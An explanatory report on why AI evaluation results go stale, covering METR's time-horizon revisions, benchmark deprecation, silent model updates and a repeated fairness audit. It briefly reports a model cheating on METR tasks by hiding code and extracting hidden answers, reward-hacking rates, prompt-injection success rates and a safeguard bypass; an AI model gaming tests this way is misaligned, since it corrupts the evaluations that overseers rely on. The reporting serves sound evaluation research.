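When the tasks, prompts or scaffold change, the evaluator should do bridge runs, which test a few models under both versions of the tool. A bridge run on Model X would supply the missing 6% and put an end to the claim that harm had doubled. The evaluator should rerun version 1.2 at the same time instead of reusing the March figure, because the provider may have changed how it serves the snapshot since then. If there are many old models, the evaluator should choose a few that differ in strength and developer. If the tool effect is small for all of these, it is probably small for the others too. If it varies widely, the evaluator has to measure the others or leave them out of the comparison.

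Rerunning every model takes more work than any other repair. For METR, whose time horizon measure is the main real example below, fully evaluating one model takes around 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks.

Once the developer retires Model X, nobody outside the company can measure the 6% or use it to split the change into +4 and −2 points. An evaluator who has kept version 1.2 frozen can still run Model Y on it and compare the resulting 1% with the old 2%, which is enough to refute the doubling.

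But old tools stop working too. According to the changelog for version 3-A of MLE-Bench, the maintainers dropped a competition about identifying whales because it was no longer available. A test graded by a closed model loses its grader when the provider retires that model. If both Model X and the old grader are gone, the evaluator can still send the version 1.2 requests to Model Y and have the new grader judge its replies together with the stored ones from Model X. If nobody kept Model X's replies, the evaluator can no longer compare the two models on equal terms.

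### Two versions of METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how capable AI models are of acting autonomously. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the values, defines this as the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures capability, but METR uses it to judge risks such as AI systems taking over AI research.

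METR times human experts on each task, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then has the model attempt each task several times, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time a human takes to do it. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

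In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original version of the measure with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

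METR's January table gives both values for seven models:

| Model | Change | Version 1.0, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, January 2026, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
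| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

A conversion factor would have failed badly here. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.5's old value by the ratio for GPT-5 would have predicted 448 minutes, but METR measured 320. For the two versions of GPT-4, the factor would even have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The new version also changed how models compare. Under version 1.0, GPT-4 1106 had a horizon 57% longer than GPT-4 0314, but under version 1.1 the two are almost equal.

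Anyone who mixed the columns in January could have made the same mistake as the reader of the Model X figures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, then had only a version 1.0 value, 173 minutes. It would have looked less capable than GPT-5, whose new value was 214 minutes, but GPT-5's version 1.0 value was only 138 minutes. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the current version in February.

Published values can also change without a new version. When METR first reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, 11 minutes less than in the January table. The difference is small compared with the estimate's interval of 75 to 350 minutes, but it means "version 1.0" can refer to more than one figure for the same model.

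METR re-measured 14 of the 33 older models. It did not re-measure the others because some were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR ran two of the 14, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, on the new tasks with the old software before their provider withdrew them.

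### METR's bridge runs

Since METR had changed both the tasks and the software, it needed to know how much each contributed. It ran five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks under both as well. For those three, the horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
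| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Neither change made much difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For o3, the new tasks added 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect, so the effect of changing the tasks may depend on the software as well as on the model. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this. METR concludes that most of the changes between versions come from the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share from the software.

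Moving the test to new software affected the results for two of the five models, although it seems like a change that should not matter. When METR compared the two sets of runs task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited them slightly better. The difference would have been hard to detect from the horizons alone, because their intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. This is a reason to keep the results for each task when doing bridge runs.

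The revision also raised the estimated speed of progress, because it lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR believes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, so the new trend describes a slightly different quantity.

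Most of the gap between METR's old and new estimates of AI progress comes from the choice of period, but some readers took the new trend as news about AI. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* says that the most relevant news in the update is that METR's estimates of progress "have gotten a lot faster". It puts current progress at about a tenfold increase per year and contrasts this with METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months, which covered 2019 to 2025. Under the original version, the doubling time was 196 days for that whole period and 109 days for models since 2024, which is already a tenfold increase per year. The change of version accounts only for the further drop from 109 days to 89.

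### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The software that fitted the curves had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026). Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The mistake had opposite effects on strong and weak models. Under the formula, a strong model that passes 80% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours if the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.8, the horizon is about 23 hours, because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer than four hours. A weak model that passes 20% of four-minute tasks has a horizon below four minutes, and the same change in slope lowers it from 60 seconds to about 42. A curve that is too shallow therefore overstates the horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones,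 which makes progress look faster than it is.

METR could fix this without running any model again, because the passes and failures were unaffected. It could therefore correct the value for a retired model as easily as for a current one.

Version 1.1 replaced the version 1.0 values, which were sound measurements made with a smaller set of tasks. The March correction is closer to a withdrawal, because the earlier figures were wrong when METR published them. Both columns of the January table contain the mistake, so they are still useful for comparing versions, but the figures for the newest models are too high.

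METR's labels mark the change of task suite but not the correction. Its results page offers "Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)" and "Time Horizon 1.0 (Mar 2025)", so a reader can see which task suite a value comes from. The correction did not get a version number. It appears in the page's dated list of updates, as a fix for a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements". Two people who quote "GPT-5, Time Horizon 1.1", one from a page saved in February and the other from the page in April, may therefore give different figures.

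The page also still contains a figure from the original version. One FAQ answer gives GPT-5 a horizon of "around 2 hours and 17 minutes", which is within a minute of the version 1.0 value of 138 minutes. The January value under version 1.1 was more than three and a half hours.

Even without mistakes, the choice of statistical model strongly affects the horizons measured for the strongest AI models. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR tried several other reasonable curves, and the highest result was about one and a half times the lowest. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, because removing a few failures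 on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

Most of the alternatives that METR tried would lower the horizons of recent models, but the new estimates generally stay within the published intervals. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that it had too few tasks that the best models fail. In May, METR added a notice to the results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

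### One set of runs, three horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the version 1.1 tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code it had hidden there, which revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

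METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

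The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the runs are the same. By comparison, no model in the January table changed by more than a factor of 2.5 between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 under the first rule but far above it under the other two. All three rules would give the same horizon for a model that never cheats, so here too the effect of the tool depends on the model.

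METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, while counting it as a success gives credit for a solution it never produced. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also suspects that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat. If so, a new version of either could change the horizon substantially, even under the usual scoring rule.

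### Trackers that add tests

Some evaluators publish results from many tests together and add tests over time, as the security company Gray Swan does with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti, a news site, reports that Gray Swan and the chip maker Nvidia introduced 12 new tests, bringing the total to 17. The tests cover areas such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias.

Adding a new test does not affect scores on the old ones, but it affects any average or overall ranking. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 2% on each of five tests and 20% on each of 12 new ones. Its average failure rate rises from 2% to almost 15% when the evaluator adds the new tests, though its behaviour has not changed. An average over the original five would still be comparable with the earlier one.

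The choice of tests can also change which company looks safest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8% on reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%.

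Changing the number of attempts would affect models' prompt injection results very unevenly. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Under the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent, the success rates for a single attempt would be about 0.2% and 17%. Going from 15 attempts to one would then lower Nemotron's figure by about 77 percentage points and Argon's by about 2.

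### When evaluators retire a whole test

Some tests are no longer worth repairing. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose seven criteria for when to deprecate a benchmark, meaning to stop using it for current and future models. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a harmful-request test.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the limit that further gains reveal little. | Every new model refuses all but one or two of the 1,000 requests. |
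| Contamination | Models have memorised test material. | A model refuses these 1,000 requests but fulfils similar ones. |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced test rewards a shortcut. | The test has no harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. |
| High annotation error rate | Too many labels or answers are wrong. | Many of the "harmful" requests are innocent. |
| Task obsolescence | The task is no longer relevant, or models have effectively solved it. | The requests concern a software flaw that everyone has long since patched. |
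| Invalidated assumptions | The test rests on a simplification that no longer holds. | The test uses single messages, but attackers now work through long conversations. |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed. | A phrase that was harmless when the authors wrote the test has become a code word. |

Even widely used tests can contain many errors. The paper cites an analysis of MMLU, a set of exam questions, that found mistakes in 57% of the virology questions it examined. The rate over the whole test was about 6.5%, so a user interested in biological risks had far more reason to drop the test than one interested in general knowledge.

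San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds and intend the criteria as flexible guidance. They think partial deprecation, such as removing leaked questions or rebalancing the set, may be enough for contamination or statistical bias. If the task is obsolete or an assumption has failed, they usually recommend dropping the whole test. In either case, they want a public report, preferably published in the same place as the benchmark, that gives the reasons, a timetable, and any replacement. If part of the test survives, they want the report to explain how to interpret past results as well.

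They also recommend always showing the version next to a benchmark's name. Readers could then assume that any model tested before a version change was given the earlier version. To do this they need the test date, but Gringras and Salahshoor found one in fewer than a fifth of the papers whose full text they could analyse.

Who decides to deprecate a benchmark matters, because developers have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good, and the benchmark's creators may want to protect their work. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations deprecate benchmarks too, with a right of appeal for the creators. If the creators have abandoned a benchmark, outsiders may be the only ones who can deprecate it.

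In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test on which Epoch AI had found large scaffold effects. San Joaquin and colleagues had already written two partly fictional deprecation reports for the SWE-bench family in 2025. One describes removing tasks with ambiguous descriptions and unreliable checks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller edition.

If a developer stops running a test, its next models have no official score to compare with those of its earlier models. Others can still use the test, and the scores of OpenAI's earlier models are still on record. To compare old and new models, someone else must either run the new models on the abandoned test, despite its faults, or run the old models on its replacement while those models are still available.

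## When the model changes

Suppose that in November the evaluator resends the 1,000 requests in version 1.2 to `model-x-20260202`. The wording, the grader and the settings are the same as in March, but 50 replies are harmful instead of 20. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Something about the target has changed, although its name is the same.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes *version drift* from *product drift*. In version drift, the identifier still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example by altering a filter, a default setting or the infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the identifier. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users see without a corresponding public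 disclosure. Both version drift and product drift can be silent, because "silent" refers to the lack of disclosure and not to the kind of change.

### A new filter on the same weights

Claude Fable 5 is an example of version drift with known dates. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, and that the US Commerce Secretary also confirmed they had been lifted.

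The redeployed system had a new safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Facchini's reading of Anthropic's documentation, the model's weights did not change.

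An evaluator who tested "Fable 5" on 10 June and again on 2 July would therefore have tested two different systems. The July system should do better on a test that counts harmful replies to cybersecurity requests. It might do worse on a coding test, because Opus 4.8 would answer some of the questions. A June result on medical advice probably still holds, because the new classifier targets one kind of cybersecurity request. Anthropic announced the change and its date, so readers can work out which of these cases applies to an older result.

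### A new model behind an old name

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 under the identifier `gemini-3.7-flash`. In its changelog for 8 October, Google (2026) announced that it now automatically routes requests for that identifier to `gemini-3.8-flash`. It redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash` the same day, so requests for either identifier now go to a different version from the one in its name.

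When Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` in June, it told developers to use other models. Software that calls a discontinued name should fail, and somebody will notice. If the old name is instead redirected to another model, the software keeps working, and an evaluator who doesn't read the changelog may publish results for 3.8 as results for 3.7.

The size of the resulting error depends on the test. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a software benchmark, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 90.8% for the new model and 81.6% for the old one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two are almost equal, at 45.4% and 45.7%. The Terminal-bench comparison is uncertain, because Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the old model 85.1% on the same test, which would reduce the gap from 9.2 points to 5.7.

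Developers have changed the model behind some names many times. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's identifier `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. A paper that reports a result for `deepseek-chat` without a date could be about any of them.

### Changes that nobody announces

Silent updates are hard to document because an outsider has to notice the change and then establish that the provider did not disclose it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that some providers might quietly serve quantized models, which store weights at lower precision, to save money. Others might switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy. In that case, an evaluator who runs a test overnight would measure a different model from the one customers use in the afternoon.

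*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared replies from 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) with replies from the weights that Meta had published for four of its Llama models. At 11 of the 31, the replies differed detectably, so customers of those endpoints were not getting quite the model that Meta had released. The comparison does not show when the difference arose or whether it made the replies worse.

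### One snapshot, a year apart

To learn whether a result still describes a model after a year, someone has to repeat the same test on the same model identifier. Facchini did this with a fairness audit. Each model played a venture capitalist who received a short startup pitch with a profile of the founder, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch was always for the same AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls per run.

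Facchini tested models in three waves over 13 months: four models on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026, and six on 18 and 19 October 2026. In the last wave, each model also judged five other pitches. The three waves totalled 248,400 calls. The prompt files from the two Septembers are identical byte for byte, so a change in wording cannot explain a change in the results between those two waves.

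Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available a year later under the same identifier and by the same route. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious ones. In 2026 the gap was €12,966. Facchini expresses these gaps as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values), which fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

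Facchini examined nine such effects, covering education, gender, five origin groups and the country of the university. A joint test shows that the overall pattern changed between the two Septembers (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up in about one comparison in 200.

However, no single effect remains statistically significant after correction in the stricter of the two analyses. The 5,400 calls use only 36 founder names, and a model may respond differently to a particular name. Treating every call as independent therefore overstates the evidence, just as near-duplicate requests would in the Model X test. After correction for nine tests, the fall in the elite premium has a p-value of 0.029 if calls are treated as independent. When Facchini analyses the data by name, the corrected p-value is 0.585. Even the largest change, a fall in the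 premium for French names from d = 0.30 to zero, has a corrected p-value of 0.131 by name. The study supports the claim that the pattern of bias changed, but not that any particular bias did.

The third wave, run five weeks after the second, shows how much the snapshot varies over a shorter time. The elite premium was 0.38, and Facchini detected no change in any of the nine effects. The elite premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but this ratio means little because the five-week change was so close to zero. For female founders and two of the origin groups, the change over a year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so it may be ordinary variation between runs.

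Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the change. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can affect the same model's output. That would be version drift, but a quiet replacement of the weights would look the same from outside. Facchini found no documentation of either for this snapshot. The auditor's 2025 records also omit the model name that the API returned, so the only evidence that the calls went to `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` is the code that made them. Facchini settled the hypotheses about change only after collecting both September waves, and so presents these results as a check on the theory, not a confirmation of it.

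### What happened with the successors

Customers whose model has gone usually move to its successor, and may assume that the old audit still applies. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, but its size varied a great deal:

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
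| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Large 2411) | 0.51 (Large 2512) | 0.57 (Large 2512) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

For all four providers with a model in the first wave, the successor's pattern of effects differed significantly from the original's. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, so the differences in the other three pairs may partly reflect a year of drift as well as the change of model. In the OpenAI pair, the difference in the elite premium itself is not significant after correction.

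DeepSeek's successor is the most instructive case, because the bias shifted from how much money founders received towards whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The new model funded them 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. Averaged over all founders, counting unfunded founders as zero, the gap rose from about €31,000 to €75,000. An auditor who looked only at the sums that funded founders received would conclude that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

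Mistral's premium more than doubled from the old model to the new one when measured as Cohen's d, but in euros it fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. Cohen's d rose because it divides the premium by the standard deviation, and the new model's offers were much less spread out.

The claim that models favour founders from elite universities held up much better than any figure for how strongly they favour them. The premium for an elite education was statistically supported in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose elite education as the test case because the premium had to be large and present in every model, so this consistency is partly a result of the design.

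### Claude's change in five weeks

Five of the models in the table ran under the same identifier in September and October 2026. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 showed no significant change after correction. But Claude Fable 5.1's gap between elite and other founders, which was €36,709 in September, grew by another €34,421 in October, and the increase remained significant even in the analysis by name (corrected p = 0.009). The API returned the same model name both times, and Facchini's code and settings were also the same.

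This is not clearly stronger evidence of drift than the GPT-4.1 result, because Facchini ran each model only once more and does not know how much Claude normally varies. The October run was also uneven, with the first fifth of the calls taking 48 minutes and the rest taking 18. Claude's offers to identical founders varied more than in September. Facchini cannot say whether the change in Claude's results was a real step or noise.

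GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of why this caution is justified. Its premium halved between September and October, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also risen within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. An auditor with only one run from each month could easily have reported this instability as a model update.

### How much notice providers give

To find out whether customers could have known about such changes in advance, Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models.

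| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | 3 months for GPT-4.1, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
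| Anthropic | 60 days | Retirement of Claude Fable 5.1 no earlier than 1 September 2027 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave half of what their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all let the provider change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the providers can edit at any time. One author coded the passages with the help of a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

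Three months' notice is enough for an evaluator to do bridge runs on a model before it is retired, if someone is watching the announcements. But these policies require notice only for retirement, not for changes to a filter or to the provider's infrastructure. Facchini found that providers usually give dates for product drift but not for version drift. The Fable 5 redeployment was an exception.

### Where a property resides and who controls the model

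Facchini explains these results with a theory of *evidence anchoring*, which starts from two questions about an audit. Does the property that it measured belong to one model or to a whole class of models? And who decides when the model changes, the organisation that has to answer for it or somebody else? The theory makes four claims about the case in which a whole class shares the property and an outside provider controls the model:

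1. *Class persistence.* The property survives when the provider changes the model.
2. *Object-bound expiry.* Evidence about one specific model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property survives.
3. *Unobservable expiry.* Neither the organisation nor its regulator can see from the evidence, or from the model's responses, when this happens, and no provider is bound to announce it.
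4. *Misanchored accountability.* The organisation ends up explaining a model that it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

Facchini uses "expires" to mean that the evidence no longer describes the model in use. Such a result is stale, but nobody has declared it expired. It would have counted against the theory if the bias had vanished in the successors, if the successors had shown exactly the same effects as the originals, or if providers had been required to announce changes in advance, but none of these was the case. However, Facchini tested only one combination of answers to the two questions, on one task, and the fourth claim is an argument from the other three that no experiment can check.

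The answer to the first question may explain why an error pattern can outlast a score, as Iacono suggests. If models fulfil more harmful requests inside stories because of training data and methods that most developers share, that finding could hold for years after Model X is gone. Evaluators can depend less on a single model by testing several generations and publishing what those generations have in common, which is one of the remedies Facchini proposes. They can also run open weights on their own machines, where nobody else can change the model.

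### Can outsiders match a model to its evaluation?

Evaluators who want to know whether a published result describes the model they are calling have to rely on what the provider discloses. Abraham and Bucknall measured this disclosure with a 29-question scorecard for nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

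| What the provider does | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| States which snapshot each alias currently denotes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety results, but readers cannot connect the results to the models the companies serve. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers call identifiers such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the report does not specify which of these produced the scores.

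Anthropic is the one partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures do not describe the model that customers use. Even an outsider who knows the right snapshot name has to take the provider's word that the weights, system prompt and filters are the same as in the evaluation.

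Chat products are even harder to trace. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but they mostly use it to announce new models and prices. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a change in what a model refuses.

One person scored all the companies, using only public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the companies independently. Some judgements could have gone the other way, and a few numbers in the paper are inconsistent (it gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in behaviour). The zero for matching responses to evaluations is more robust, since Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. A low score means a company discloses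 little, though it may still be careful in private.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, shows that a stronger link is technically possible. It identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a string of characters computed from the files, which changes if even a single bit of them changes. An evaluator who records the hash can later call the identical deployment. The evaluator must still trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but there is no ambiguity about which files those are. A developer such as OpenAI could do something similar without revealing its weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

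The same scorecard covers seven hosting companies, whose practices matter to an evaluator who has lost access to a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer. An evaluator who missed the first deadline could have done a bridge run there. But the same model can behave differently on another host. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not, so a harmful-request test may give a lower rate on Azure even if the weights are identical.

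### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known claim that a model had changed while keeping the same name comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in July 2023. They compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in mathematics, code and the handling of sensitive questions. Most strikingly, when asked whether a given number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers mistakenly took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

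The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "not prime" gets zero, even if neither can identify primes. When they tested numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On this reading, the model's usual answer had changed, but it had little ability to identify primes in the first place.

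Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing achieves on an equal mix of primes and composites. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. So the objection explains why the first figures were so extreme, but perhaps not the whole decline. Both sides agreed that the behaviour had changed, which was a problem for any customer whose software relied on the March version's behaviour.

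Not every comparison of this kind finds a change. Facchini cites a later study by other researchers in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers in tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions.

A test with only harmful requests has the same weakness as the test with only primes, because a model that refuses everything would score well. The Fable 5 classifier, which flags more innocent coding requests, is a mild real example.

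### How outsiders detect a change

The easiest check is to read the model name returned with each reply. The name may reveal a redirect, but the provider supplies it, and in Facchini's data it stayed the same while Claude's results changed. Outsiders who want independent evidence have to examine the replies.

One way to detect a change in the model is to repeat a fixed set of prompts and compare the scores. This measures what the evaluator cares about, but it takes many calls. If Model X's true rate rises from 2% to 4%, comparing two runs of 1,000 requests will detect the change about 75% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 3%, the comparison will detect it about 30% of the time, and each run would need around 3,800 requests to raise that to 80%. Facchini's runs of 5,400 calls had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the elite premium if the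 calls are treated as independent. In the analysis by name, the change had to be 0.18 for the same chance of detection.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An evaluator who compares an unchanged Model X with its baseline every month, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, but the evaluator then needs even more calls to catch real changes.

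A *two-sample test* compares the text of replies rather than their scores. The evaluator collects replies to the same prompts at two different times and measures how far apart the two sets are, for example by comparing short strings of characters. The evaluator then shuffles the replies between the sets many times. If the shuffled sets are hardly ever as far apart as the real ones, the model has probably changed. Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind on the Llama endpoints. With an average of ten replies per prompt, its median detection rate (power) across various alterations was 77.4%.

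The most sensitive method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token before it picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Suppose an update raises the probability that a reply begins with "Yes" from 60% to 62%. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read off the difference almost directly, but one who sees only the replies would need about 9,300 from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

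The token probabilities that an API reports fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* averages them over repeated calls. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is a tiny amount of further training. It needs only one token of output per call, and the paper puts its cost at a thousandth of that of earlier methods. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned these probabilities.

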